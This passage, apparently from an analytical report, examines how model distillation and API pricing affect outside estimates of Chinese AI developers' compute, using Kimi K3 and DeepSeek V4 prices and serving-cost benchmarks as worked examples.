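Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. Chan pointed to the innovations that Chinese developers publish. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers made a similar case for that model. This argument is strongest for model design, because a model's outputs do not reveal how it was built. DeepSeek could not have learned its sparse attention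 from Claude's answers, for example. The argument is weaker for reasoning and agents' skills, which the alleged distillation campaigns targeted.

Both sides agree that a distiller needs its own chips. Anthropic defends export controls by arguing that extraction on this scale takes advanced chips, and Moonshot's own account of K3's reinforcement learning describes a great deal of post-training compute. The White House accused Moonshot in July of both large-scale distillation and access to banned Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Distillation would mean that K3's score exaggerates Moonshot's compute, while banned chips would mean that an estimate based on legal purchases is too low.

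Much of the public argument concerns fairness, which has no bearing on anyone's compute. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that critics of Anthropic's February post brought up its $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. The lack of a lawsuit matters more, because a trial could have put the evidence on record. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough.

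Changes in access may provide better evidence. In October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If distillation is central to the accused companies' strategy, their next models should fall further behind, unless the companies have switched to distilling other models or already have enough data.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers another comparison. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). But ByteDance is far richer than the start-ups, so any difference between its models and theirs could have several causes.

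Based on the evidence, distillation probably helped the accused companies' post-training but is unlikely to account for most of what they have built. There is no good measurement of its contribution within that range.

### Traces in the finished model

Outsiders can't see a developer's training data, so they check a model's answers for signs that it was trained on another model's outputs. One sign is the name a model gives itself. The blogger ignacyr writes that Kimi K3 identifies itself as Claude 15% of the time and that people have found its answers similar to those of other models. But the web now contains many conversations with Claude, and a model can pick up both the name and the phrasing from ordinary pre-training. It can also pick them up from another model that learned from Claude.

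A model may also appear to have been trained on Claude's outputs because its developer forwarded requests to Claude. In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly done this with some customers' requests and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek had done the same. A tester whose request was forwarded would see Claude's name and style even without such training, and would also credit Claude's score to the wrong model. Testers can avoid both problems by running the published weights on chips the developer doesn't control.

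Uneven skill is another possible sign of this training. A student model trained on a teacher's coding sessions should be better at coding than its general ability predicts, and the gap may show up on tests its developer could not prepare for. However, developers also focus on coding because customers pay for it, and tuning to public benchmarks produces much the same pattern.

Timing is at most weak evidence that a developer trained on a foreign model's outputs. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A student model that improves soon after a foreign release could therefore have learned from the new model. Gordon (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and described it as competitive with Claude Fable 5. China's Commerce Ministry argues, in CSET's translation,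 that the very short interval between Chinese and American releases counts against distillation. The interval does make it unlikely that a developer built a whole model from the new teacher's outputs, but post-training can use new data within weeks. Rivals working on the same problems also tend to make similar gains at similar times without copying.

The most direct evidence is in the teacher model's account records, which only that model's developer can see. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said shortly after K3's release that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI already had access to the finished model, but did not publicly accuse Moonshot until the end of September.

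### Correcting an estimate

The correction always lowers an estimate based on a score, but nobody knows by how much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 9 points, a gain of *x* points from a teacher makes the estimate too high by a factor of 10^(*x*/9):

| Points gained from the teacher | Student's compute overestimated by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times |
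| 3 | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 3.6 times |
| 6.6 | 5.4 times |

The last row uses the gain that DeepSeek got from turning V3 into R1, which is a rough guide to what reasoning training can add in total. The error would reach fivefold only if a foreign teacher supplied a gain that large. For Kimi K3, a comparison with Claude Fable 5 at equal efficiency implied a little over a quarter of Anthropic's training compute. If 3 of K3's points came from a teacher, the implied share would fall to about an eighth.

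An outsider should not apply this correction twice. Measured efficiency already includes the effect of distillation, so the finding that Moonshot was two to four times as efficient as OpenAI may partly reflect what Moonshot learned from American models. An estimate for Alibaba's closed Qwen models based on DeepSeek's and Z.ai's known compute also needs little correction if all three companies distilled to a similar extent. The same reference models would make an estimate for ByteDance too low if ByteDance kept to its ban, because it would have needed more compute of its own to reach the same score.

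Distillation barely affects an estimate of training compute from parameters and tokens, but it can distort an estimate of the whole fleet based on that training run. A company that gets tested tasks, solutions and grades from a teacher model can skip some of its own experiments, as other imitators do, so the usual ratio of fleet to training compute may overstate its fleet. The companies' R&D may also have benefited in other ways, since Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study model architectures.

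The forwarded requests have almost no effect on an estimate of serving capacity. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 from Moonshot over one ten-day period. If each used 5,000 tokens, they totaled about 150 million tokens a day. Two H100s could process that many at the earlier example's rate of 100 million tokens a day per chip.

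## What does an API price say about the cost of serving a model?

Developers that disclose nothing about their chips usually still publish API prices. Serving a token occupies a chip for a small fraction of a second, so the price depends partly on how much chip time a token needs. It also depends on what the hardware costs and how much profit or loss the developer accepts.

### The price equation

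For a company that sells access to a model,

price per token = (cost of a chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour) × (1 + markup)

The markup is profit as a share of cost. At a markup of 100% the price is twice the cost, and a negative markup means a loss. An outsider who wants the amount of hardware behind each token can rearrange the equation:

chip-hours per token = price ÷ (cost of a chip-hour × (1 + markup))

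Suppose a company charges $1 per million tokens and its chips cost $2 an hour each. Serving a million tokens takes half a chip-hour if the company makes no profit, but only a tenth of a chip-hour if its markup is 400%. We can't tell from the price alone which is true.

The cost of a chip-hour is easier to estimate than the markup. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that owning and running chips at large scale costs $1.17 an hour for an H100 and $2.31 for Nvidia's newer GB300. Renting costs more because the owner adds a profit. A wrong guess about the chip or the contract might change the answer by a factor of two, which is small compared with the possible error in the markup.

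Most price lists have separate prices for cache hits, other input tokens and output tokens. An outsider needs to know what share of tokens falls into each category to calculate the average price of a token, and developers rarely publish those shares.

### DeepSeek's accounts for one day

DeepSeek did publish it, for the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. Its V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 226.75 servers, or nodes, with eight H800s each. That is 1,814 chips, and at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour they cost $87,072 for the day. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* gives the token counts and R1's prices, which together produce a theoretical revenue:

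| Type of token | Tokens (billions) | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, cache hit | 342 | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Input, no cache hit | 266 | $0.55 | $146,100 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,900 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, or 6.5 times the cost. The company called this a profit margin of 545%, which is a markup as the term is used here. Margin more commonly means profit as a share of revenue, which in this case is 85%.

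An analyst who knew the tokens and prices but assumed that DeepSeek sold at cost would divide the day's revenue at those prices, $562,027, by the daily rent for one chip, $48. The result is about 11,700 chips, 6.5 times the actual number.

The accounts are consistent with DeepSeek's stated processing speeds of about 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second per node. At those speeds, the day's input would occupy 95 nodes and its output 131, for a total of 226, almost exactly the reported average. Input therefore cost about $0.06 per million tokens to process, and output about $0.30 to generate. R1's output price was 7.3 times cost and the average input price was 5.3 times cost, so markups can differ even within one developer's price list.

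Outsiders have come close to reproducing these speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s with open-source software. Each node processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens per second. LMSYS calculated a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price for its chat model. That figure is consistent with $2 per chip-hour for the nodes that generate output, and it excludes the nodes that process input. Chips are also busier in a benchmark than when serving real customers. Even so, the test makes it unlikely that DeepSeek had understated its costs by a large factor.

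DeepSeek's actual revenue was far below the theoretical $562,027 because its website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1, and API customers got a discount at night. DeepSeek did not say how much it collected, but 15.5% of the theoretical sum would have covered the rent. Durán, in *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, adds that the costs exclude research and training.

An analyst who treats revenue as cost can therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of chips, depending on which revenue figure they use. Multiplying list prices by all tokens gives far too many chips. If DeepSeek had collected a tenth of the theoretical revenue and reported that amount, an analyst who treated it as cost would have inferred about 1,200 chips, which is too few.

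Even a correct calculation would have given only the average number of chips serving users. The number of nodes peaked at 278, or 2,224 chips, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. At night, DeepSeek moved nodes from serving to research and training, and chips that served no users that day don't appear in the accounts.

### What independent hosts charge

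When a model has open weights, outsiders can compare the developer's price with those of other companies that host it. These hosts did not pay to develop the model, and customers can easily switch between them. If the host with the lowest price isn't losing money, that price is an upper limit on what it costs an efficient company to serve the model.

MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), a short study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this method on prices from around the end of 2024. It found that hosts charged very different amounts for the same model. The prices below are per million tokens, with three input tokens for each output token:

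| Model | Cheapest host | Median host | Most expensive host | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | $0.20 | $0.70 | $2.90 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | $0.90 | $3.50 | $9.50 | 10.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | $0.60 | not given | $3.00 | 5.0 |

An analyst who saw only one host's price for Llama 3.1-70B could therefore overestimate the cost of serving it by a factor of 14. Some of the price differences may reflect differences in the service, such as speed, reliability and the length of text the model accepts. Some hosts also cut costs by storing the weights at lower precision, and they don't always disclose this. Other explanations are unrelated to hardware. For example, a company that already buys everything from Amazon may use Amazon's service even though it is more expensive. MIRI could not tell how much each factor contributed.

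The lowest API price is a better guide to the cost of serving a model than the average price, but it is an upper limit on that cost only if the cheapest host breaks even. MIRI doubts this assumption because young companies often sell at a loss to win customers.

Hosts may also copy the developer's price instead of competing down to cost. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosts of mostly Chinese models in late 2025, using data from their own company's routing service. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the official price, while speed and latency varied widely. MIRI's results for Llama look very different, possibly because Meta was not selling access to Llama at the time, so hosts had no official price to copy. Where hosts do copy the official price, their matching prices add little evidence about cost.

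The prices hosts charge for Kimi K3 may be a poor guide to the cost of serving it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found seven hosts offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The license requires any hosting business with revenue above $20 million a year to sign an agreement with Moonshot first. The terms of those agreements are private, but a fee or a minimum price would keep hosts' prices above their computing costs. CloudPrice later listed 26 hosts for the model, and the lowest output price was still $12.50 per million tokens, compared with Moonshot's $15.

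Independent hosts charged more than DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed DeepSeek's price as $0.18 per million tokens for a typical mix of cache hits, input and output. The cheapest of the other hosts, DeepInfra, charged $0.59, and the most expensive charged 10.9 times as much as DeepSeek. If DeepInfra wasn't losing money, serving the model cost at most $0.59 per million tokens, but that doesn't show whether DeepSeek was making money at $0.18.

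DeepSeek then charged more for the August version of the model, which is the same size. According to DeepInfra's figures, DeepSeek's price for a typical mix rose nearly fourfold to $0.69, while DeepInfra's own price stayed at $0.59. Two other hosts, Novita and Nebius, charged the same input and output prices as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's serving cost probably didn't nearly quadruple while a competitor's price stayed the same. Its markup must have changed, but the reason can't be determined from its price list.

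Independent hosts have their own markups, which also differ by type of token. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) estimates them for Crusoe, a cloud company that charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-R1. Serving the model at Crusoe's speed should have cost at most $0.23 per million tokens for input and $2.96 for output, so Crusoe charged about six times the estimated cost for input and 1.8 times for output. The estimate assumes good software, no cache hits and chips that are never idle, so the real markups were probably smaller.

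The lowest host price is also less reliable for Chinese developers, because it sets an upper limit on cost only for a company with access to the same chips as the host. American hosts can buy chips that Chinese developers can't legally import, so DeepSeek's own cost could be higher than the price at which an American host makes a profit.

### One price, many amounts of hardware

The effect of the chip is large enough to measure. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, formerly called InferenceMax, a benchmark that serves the same models on different chips and calculates the cost. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips. Costs are per million tokens, counting input and output together:

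| Output speed (tokens per second per user) | Cost on H100 | Cost on GB200 | Cost ratio | Ratio of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 | 11 |
| 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 | 25 |
| 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 | 32 |

The last column is calculated from hourly costs of $1.17 for an H100 and $1.86 for a GB200. The GB200 costs more per hour, so the difference in the number of chips is larger than the difference in cost.

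A company that sells a trillion tokens of R1 a day, at an average of $0.60 per million and a speed of 54 tokens per second, could be running about 21,000 H100s with a markup of 2% over its costs, or about 1,800 GB200s with a markup of 630%. Its customers would see the same price and speed in both cases. A GB200 chip has roughly 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the second fleet would equal about 4,600 H100s, which is still less than a quarter of the first.

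The GB200's advantage comes largely from the fast links among its 72 chips, which suit models with many experts. The difference between generations is smaller for chips connected in groups of eight. At 59 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.93 on the H200 and $0.20 on the newer B200, a factor of 4.7, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能*, a Chinese-language page of the benchmark.

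Even chips of the same generation can differ this much in cost at high speeds. At 200 tokens per second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs $1.41 per million tokens to serve on Nvidia's B300 and $5.92 on the GB200, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. The GB200, which was much cheaper than the H100 for R1, is the most expensive of the chips that reach this speed. To estimate the cost of serving a model, an outsider who knew the generation of a developer's chips would still need to know the exact type and how the developer used it.

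Speed also affects cost, because faster replies require smaller batches. Patel and colleagues found that raising R1's speed on B200s from 50 to 125 tokens per second increased the cost from $0.56 to about $4 per million output tokens. Similarly, Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 offers about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. A company can also sell slower service for less. The host Doubleword lists *Kimi K3* output at $15 per million tokens in real time and $7.50 if the customer can wait overnight.

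Better software can cut the cost of serving a model within weeks, without new chips. Multi-token prediction, for example, lets a model propose several tokens ahead and check them together. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, it cut R1's cost on GB300s at 150 tokens per second from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that engineers made V4 more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of its release, though it barely worked on them at first. Costs also fall for models whose software already works well. In autumn 2026, the cost of serving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by 56% on the B300 and 40% on AMD's MI355X within weeks, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*.

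A developer seldom changes its prices every time its engineers improve the software. If serving costs halve and the price stays the same, an analyst who assumes the old markup will estimate twice as much hardware as the developer uses.

InferenceX can't supply the missing number of tokens per chip-hour for Chinese developers, because it tests the versions of Nvidia's and AMD's chips sold in Western markets. Many Chinese developers use H20s, H800s or Huawei's Ascend chips instead. DeepSeek's 2025 accounts provide a measured figure for the H800, but it is for an older model running on older software.

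### Does a higher price mean a bigger model?

A larger model needs more arithmetic and more memory for each token, so its price should be higher. MIRI found that this holds fairly well for ordinary models (those without experts). Across nine open models, the lowest price per million tokens was about $0.03 plus $0.02 for every ten billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model usually costs as much as an ordinary model whose size is between its active and total parameter counts, probably because the idle experts still take up memory.

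Chinese models in July 2026 fit this pattern badly. The output prices in the table below come from Gordon (2026), *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. The measured costs come from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*. They are for agent traffic at 50 tokens per second on the MI355X, the only chip with a result for all three models.

| Model | Total parameters | Output price per million tokens | Measured cost per million tokens |
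|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | $15.00 | $0.063 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | $4.40 | $0.024 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | $0.87 | $0.018 |

The measured costs include cache hits, which make up most of an agent's tokens, so they are much lower than the output prices and can't be used to calculate a markup. Only the ratios between models are comparable.

Kimi K3's output price is 17 times V4-Pro's, but K3 has only about twice as many active parameters (104 billion compared with 49 billion). An analyst who assumed that price rises in proportion to active parameters would estimate from V4-Pro that K3 had about 845 billion, eight times the true number. Estimating from K3 instead would give 6 billion for V4-Pro, an eighth of the true number. GLM-5.2 costs five times as much as V4-Pro but has less than half as many total parameters, so ranking the two models' sizes by price would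 put them in the wrong order.

K3 is more expensive to serve than its size suggests. It costs 3.5 times as much as V4-Pro on both the MI355X and the GB300, and about nine times as much on the B300. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips, and it has no built-in multi-token prediction, according to SemiAnalysis' page for *Kimi K3*. If 3.5 is the right ratio, the remaining factor of about five in the price difference would reflect the two companies' markups. At DeepSeek's later output price of $3.96 for the August version, K3's price would be 3.8 times as high, close to the ratio of measured costs. The same comparison would therefore have worked reasonably well a few months later, but an outsider could not have told from the July prices that it would fail.

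Closed models have no independent hosts whose prices could be used to estimate the markup. MIRI used the trend in the lowest prices to calculate the largest model that the market could serve at a closed model's price. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the result was 2.8 trillion parameters, and MIRI expected the true size to be smaller. For the original GPT-4, MIRI did the reverse and estimated the cost of serving the model from its rumored architecture. GPT-4's price was 18 times the estimated cost if OpenAI was as efficient as the cheapest hosts, 4.5 times if the estimate was based on Together AI's prices, and twice if it was based on Microsoft's. MIRI settled on a range of 1 to 10 times the cost.

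Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti make a more ambitious attempt in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, a June 2026 conference paper. They took models of known size from a database of about 276 models, fitted a curve relating input price to parameter count for each year, and used the curves to estimate the sizes of closed models. The correlation between price and size rose from 0.38 in 2024 to 0.80 in 2026. The 2026 curve accounts for 58% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

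Premoli and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, with an input price of $5 per million tokens, has 46 trillion parameters, with a range from 14 to 150 trillion. They estimate 74 trillion for GPT-5.2 and 11 trillion for the newer GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 costs more. This is because they used the 2025 curve for GPT-5.2 and the 2026 curve for GPT-5.4. Their estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro, at $21, is about 145,000 trillion, which they present as a sign that the method fails outside the range of its data.

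These results arise because price rises more slowly than size along the curves, so when the researchers estimate size from price, the estimate rises faster than the price. Their estimates imply that size grows with roughly the square of the price on the 2026 curve and the cube on the 2025 curve. If a developer doubled its markup, its model would therefore appear about four times as large on the 2026 curve and eight times as large on the 2025 curve.

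The two Chinese models provide a test of the method because both came out after the researchers had collected their data. K3's input price is $3, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's. At that price, the 2026 curve gives an estimate of 16.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 5 to 54 trillion, but K3 has 2.8 trillion. V4-Pro's input price was $0.435, according to AI Model Matrix's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, and the curve gives an estimate of about 350 billion parameters, less than a quarter of the actual number. These estimates imply that K3 is nearly 50 times as large as V4-Pro, but it is less than twice as large.

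Another approach estimates a model's size without using prices, by testing how many obscure facts it knows, since storing facts takes parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calibrated such a test on 93 open models. When each model was left out of the calibration in turn, the test predicted the size of 72% of them to within a factor of two. The 90% range is about a factor of three either way, and a model that refuses many questions looks smaller than it is. For mixtures of experts, the test tracks total parameters better than active ones. It can therefore help estimate how much memory a closed model needs, but is much less useful for estimating the arithmetic needed for each token.

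## When does a price reflect subsidy, scarcity or strategy?

DeepSeek charged 24 yuan per million output tokens for V4-Pro in April 2026, 6 yuan in May and up to 27 yuan in August. The model had 1.6 trillion parameters throughout. An analyst who assumed a constant markup would have concluded that the amount of hardware needed to produce each token fell by three quarters and then more than quadrupled.

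A developer's price can differ from its costs for several reasons. The developer may sell at a loss to win users, or a parent company or government may pay some of its costs. The developer may also charge more because it has too few chips to meet demand, or less because it expects cheaper chips soon.

### How each reason distorts an estimate

If a developer charges $1 per million tokens and uses chips that rent for $2 an hour, an analyst who assumes a 100% markup would estimate that a million tokens take 0.25 chip-hours. The table shows how far off this estimate could be.

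| What is really happening | True chip-hours per million tokens | The analyst's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sells at half of cost | 1.0 | 4 times too low |
| A backer pays half the chip bill, and the developer charges twice its own share | 0.5 | 2 times too low |
| Chips are scarce, and the price is 8 times cost | 0.06 | 4 times too high |
| The developer expects its cost to halve and charges twice the future cost | 0.5 | 2 times too low until the new chips arrive |

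These errors concern the hardware needed for each token. People also treat a low price as a sign that a developer has plenty of chips, which leads to errors in the opposite direction. A company that sells at a loss, or sets prices based on chips it has not yet received, seems to have a larger fleet than it does. A scarcity price is a sign that a company has too few chips to meet demand, but even a company with a very large fleet can run short.

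### V4-Pro's prices from April to September

DeepSeek released the preview of V4-Pro on April 24. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) gives the price as $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic. V4-Pro still cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash, which DeepSeek attributed to "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (Baptista, Reuters, April 24). The company expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 supernodes, large groups of linked chips, in quantity in the second half of the year.

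DeepSeek cut prices sooner, reducing the price of cache hits to a tenth of its previous level two days after the launch, according to AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves*. It also offered a 75% discount on V4-Pro, which it made permanent on May 23. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) notes that DeepSeek did not say whether a larger supply of Ascend 950s was the reason.

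On June 29, DeepSeek told customers that it would double its prices during peak hours, from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time. *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reported that this would raise the price of V4-Pro's output to 12 yuan at those times. The surcharge was due to start with the official version of V4, expected in mid-July. DeepSeek did not release the official V4-Pro until August 13, and by then it had decided on a much larger increase. The flat rates stayed in force until the release, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026).

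The August prices didn't last long either. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on September 10, and four days later it began sending all V4-Pro requests to the new model and charging that model's lower rates.

| Price in yuan per million tokens | Cache hit | Other input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 75% discount | 0.1 | 12 | 24 |
| After the discount | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
| From mid-August, peak | 0.3 | 9 | 27 |
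| From mid-August, off-peak | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| From September 14 (V4.1 Flash), peak | 0.04 | 2 | 8 |
| From September 14 (V4.1 Flash), off-peak | 0.02 | 1 | 4 |

DeepSeek had promised lower prices in the second half of the year, but V4-Pro's peak price in August was higher than its launch price. The off-peak price was 44% below it.

Other companies can still host the April version because its weights are public. On December 4, its price on the marketplace OpenRouter was about $1.51 per million output tokens, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). The site attributes the price changes it tracks to DeepSeek, but they more likely reflect other hosts, because DeepSeek had phased the model out in September. One of the changes was a 51% rise in the input price in one day, which is too fast to come from the cost of serving the model.

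### New chips, better software, market share or a bet?

Comparing V4-Pro with V4-Flash helps explain Pro's launch price, since DeepSeek designed and served both. Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as Flash and 5.6 times as many in total. If both models had the same markup, Pro's output should have cost roughly four to six times as much. It cost 12 times as much at launch and 3 times as much after the discount. Scarcity therefore probably at least doubled the launch price, as DeepSeek's own explanation suggests. This assumes that DeepSeek ran both models on similar chips.

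It is less clear how DeepSeek was able to drop that premium in May. According to a leaked record of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors, examined in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek. If most of them arrived by May, the discount could reflect real capacity, but DeepSeek hasn't published the delivery dates. The August price increase doesn't rule out new chips, since demand may have grown faster than supply.

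The 75% discount looks more like a commercial decision than a result of better software. It was the same for cache hits and for output, which use hardware very differently, and a software improvement would be unlikely to reduce both costs by the same proportion. Better software could still have contributed, because engineers sped up V4 a great deal on some chips in its first weeks, and a company can pass on uneven savings as one round number.

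A bid for market share best fits what happened next. Jiang writes that the discount started a price war and forced ByteDance and Tencent to follow. DeepSeek was also raising money, and it made the discount permanent three days after the investor meeting. In *DeepSeek模型单日吞下8万亿Token，OpenAI打折追赶*, 吕 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that V4-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter by the week of July 27. DeepSeek announced its large price increase less than two weeks later. A company that attracts users with low prices and then charges them more would be expected to act this way, but so would one that ran out of chips because its discount was too popular.

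Finally, DeepSeek may have based its May price on the hardware it expected to have later in the year. It had already told customers that such hardware would make V4-Pro cheaper. If the May price was set this way, it should have stayed low once the chips arrived, so the August increase is evidence against this explanation unless Huawei delivered late.

Comparing DeepSeek's prices with those of independent hosts can partly show whether a price change reflects costs. Better public software lowers the hosts' costs too, so their prices should fall along with DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek cuts its price only to win users, the hosts' prices need not change. DeepInfra's price for V4-Pro didn't move when DeepSeek's rose in August, which points to a change in DeepSeek's markup. This comparison can't detect savings from DeepSeek's private software or from Huawei chips that the hosts don't use.

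The peak surcharge is better evidence of scarcity. A chip costs its owner about the same at 10 a.m. as at 10 p.m., so a doubled daytime price must come from demand. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares the scheme to electricity markets. Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's stated purpose in August was "to allocate resources more reasonably". The off-peak price is therefore better for estimating cost, and the peak price would double the result. If DeepSeek acquired many more chips, the surcharge should shrink or disappear, but it was still 100% after the September cut.

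### The September cut and the cost of memory

The evidence for a real fall in cost is strongest for the September cut. DeepSeek (2026) said V4.1 Flash let it serve more users at a lower cost and that it was passing on the savings. The new model stores its record of a conversation in a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk space that the previous generation needed. It uses 8 billion active parameters to read input and 16 billion to write output, while V4-Flash used 13 billion for both.

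The price changes follow that pattern. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek cut the price of cache hits, which depend on stored records, by 60%. The peak output price fell only 9%, from V4-Flash's $1.32 to $1.20. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) gives the off-peak price as $0.60. In August, DeepSeek had raised V4-Pro's price for cache hits twelvefold, far more than its price for output. It may have found that the old price didn't cover the cost of storing so many conversations.

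Efficiency doesn't explain DeepSeek's new prices. V4-Flash's output cost 2 yuan at the start of August. V4.1 Flash's output costs 4 yuan off-peak and 8 yuan at peak, though DeepSeek describes the model as cheaper to serve. Either the old price was near or below cost, or the new one includes a larger markup.

### Is DeepSeek selling below cost?

*DeepSeek把核心商业秘密也开源了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports figures that DeepSeek published in October. One cluster serving V4.1 Flash earns $38 per chip-hour at off-peak prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a GB300, a newer and more expensive chip than most Chinese developers can buy, costs $2.31 an hour. DeepSeek's revenue per chip-hour would be about 16 times that cost.

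The $38 may be a theoretical sum, like the one DeepSeek published in 2025, which counted free users as if they paid. It may also come from a cluster that is busier than average. Even if DeepSeek collected only a tenth of it, the revenue would exceed the cost of a GB300. 卜 reports in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that the company's serving software runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and the figure doesn't show which chips the revenue came from.

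Competitors' prices also suggest that DeepSeek makes a profit on V4.1 Flash. On October 8, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page that tracks hosts' prices, listed 31 companies selling the model. Per million tokens, one of them, Morph, charged less than DeepSeek's off-peak prices for output ($0.42 compared with $0.60) and new input ($0.023 compared with $0.15), but more for cache hits ($0.01 compared with $0.003). For an agent with 95% cache hits and one output token for every hundred input tokens, Morph's bill would be 9% lower than DeepSeek's off-peak bill and less than half its peak bill. Young hosts may be selling at a loss, so this is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's own figures.

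None of this shows that V4-Pro made money in June at 6 yuan, and DeepSeek could have afforded a loss. It raised about 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round, and Liang told the investors that sales to businesses might bring in a few hundred million dollars in 2026. If DeepSeek sold $300 million of tokens for half of what they cost to serve, it would lose $300 million, about 4% of the money it raised.

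Audited accounts would be better evidence. DeepSeek has begun preparing to list its shares, and a prospectus would have to disclose its cost of sales. A company-wide gross margin would still combine the API with the free chatbot, so an analyst would need separate figures for the API to tell whether its prices cover its costs.

### Liang's ten-month rule

Liang reportedly told the same investors that DeepSeek sets its prices so that its chips pay for themselves in ten months. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes this as roughly a sixfold profit on the cost of compute, and as consistent with the 545% markup that DeepSeek published in 2025. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript.

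The sixfold figure depends on how long the chips last. kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog* bases it on a server life of three to five years. If a chip earns back its purchase price every ten months, it earns 3.6 times that price in three years and 6 times in five. The sixfold figure therefore holds only if the chip lasts the full five years and the price of tokens doesn't fall in that time.

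The comparison with the 545% markup is also loose, because that markup was measured against rent rather than the chip's purchase price. For a chip that costs an illustrative $30,000, a ten-month payback requires revenue of about $4.10 an hour, which is only about 105% above the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed as rent. DeepSeek's theoretical revenue in 2025 was $12.90 per chip-hour, enough to pay for the same chip in a little over three months. If DeepSeek really follows the ten-month rule, an analyst who assumed that it charges six times a $2 rent would therefore underestimate its hardware by a factor of about three.

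The October figure is even harder to reconcile with the rule. At $38 an hour, a $30,000 chip pays for itself in 33 days. Each chip would have to cost about $277,000 for the payback to take ten months. The rule may refer to DeepSeek's actual revenue across all its serving chips, including idle ones and those that serve free users. DeepSeek may also have abandoned the rule when it raised prices in August.

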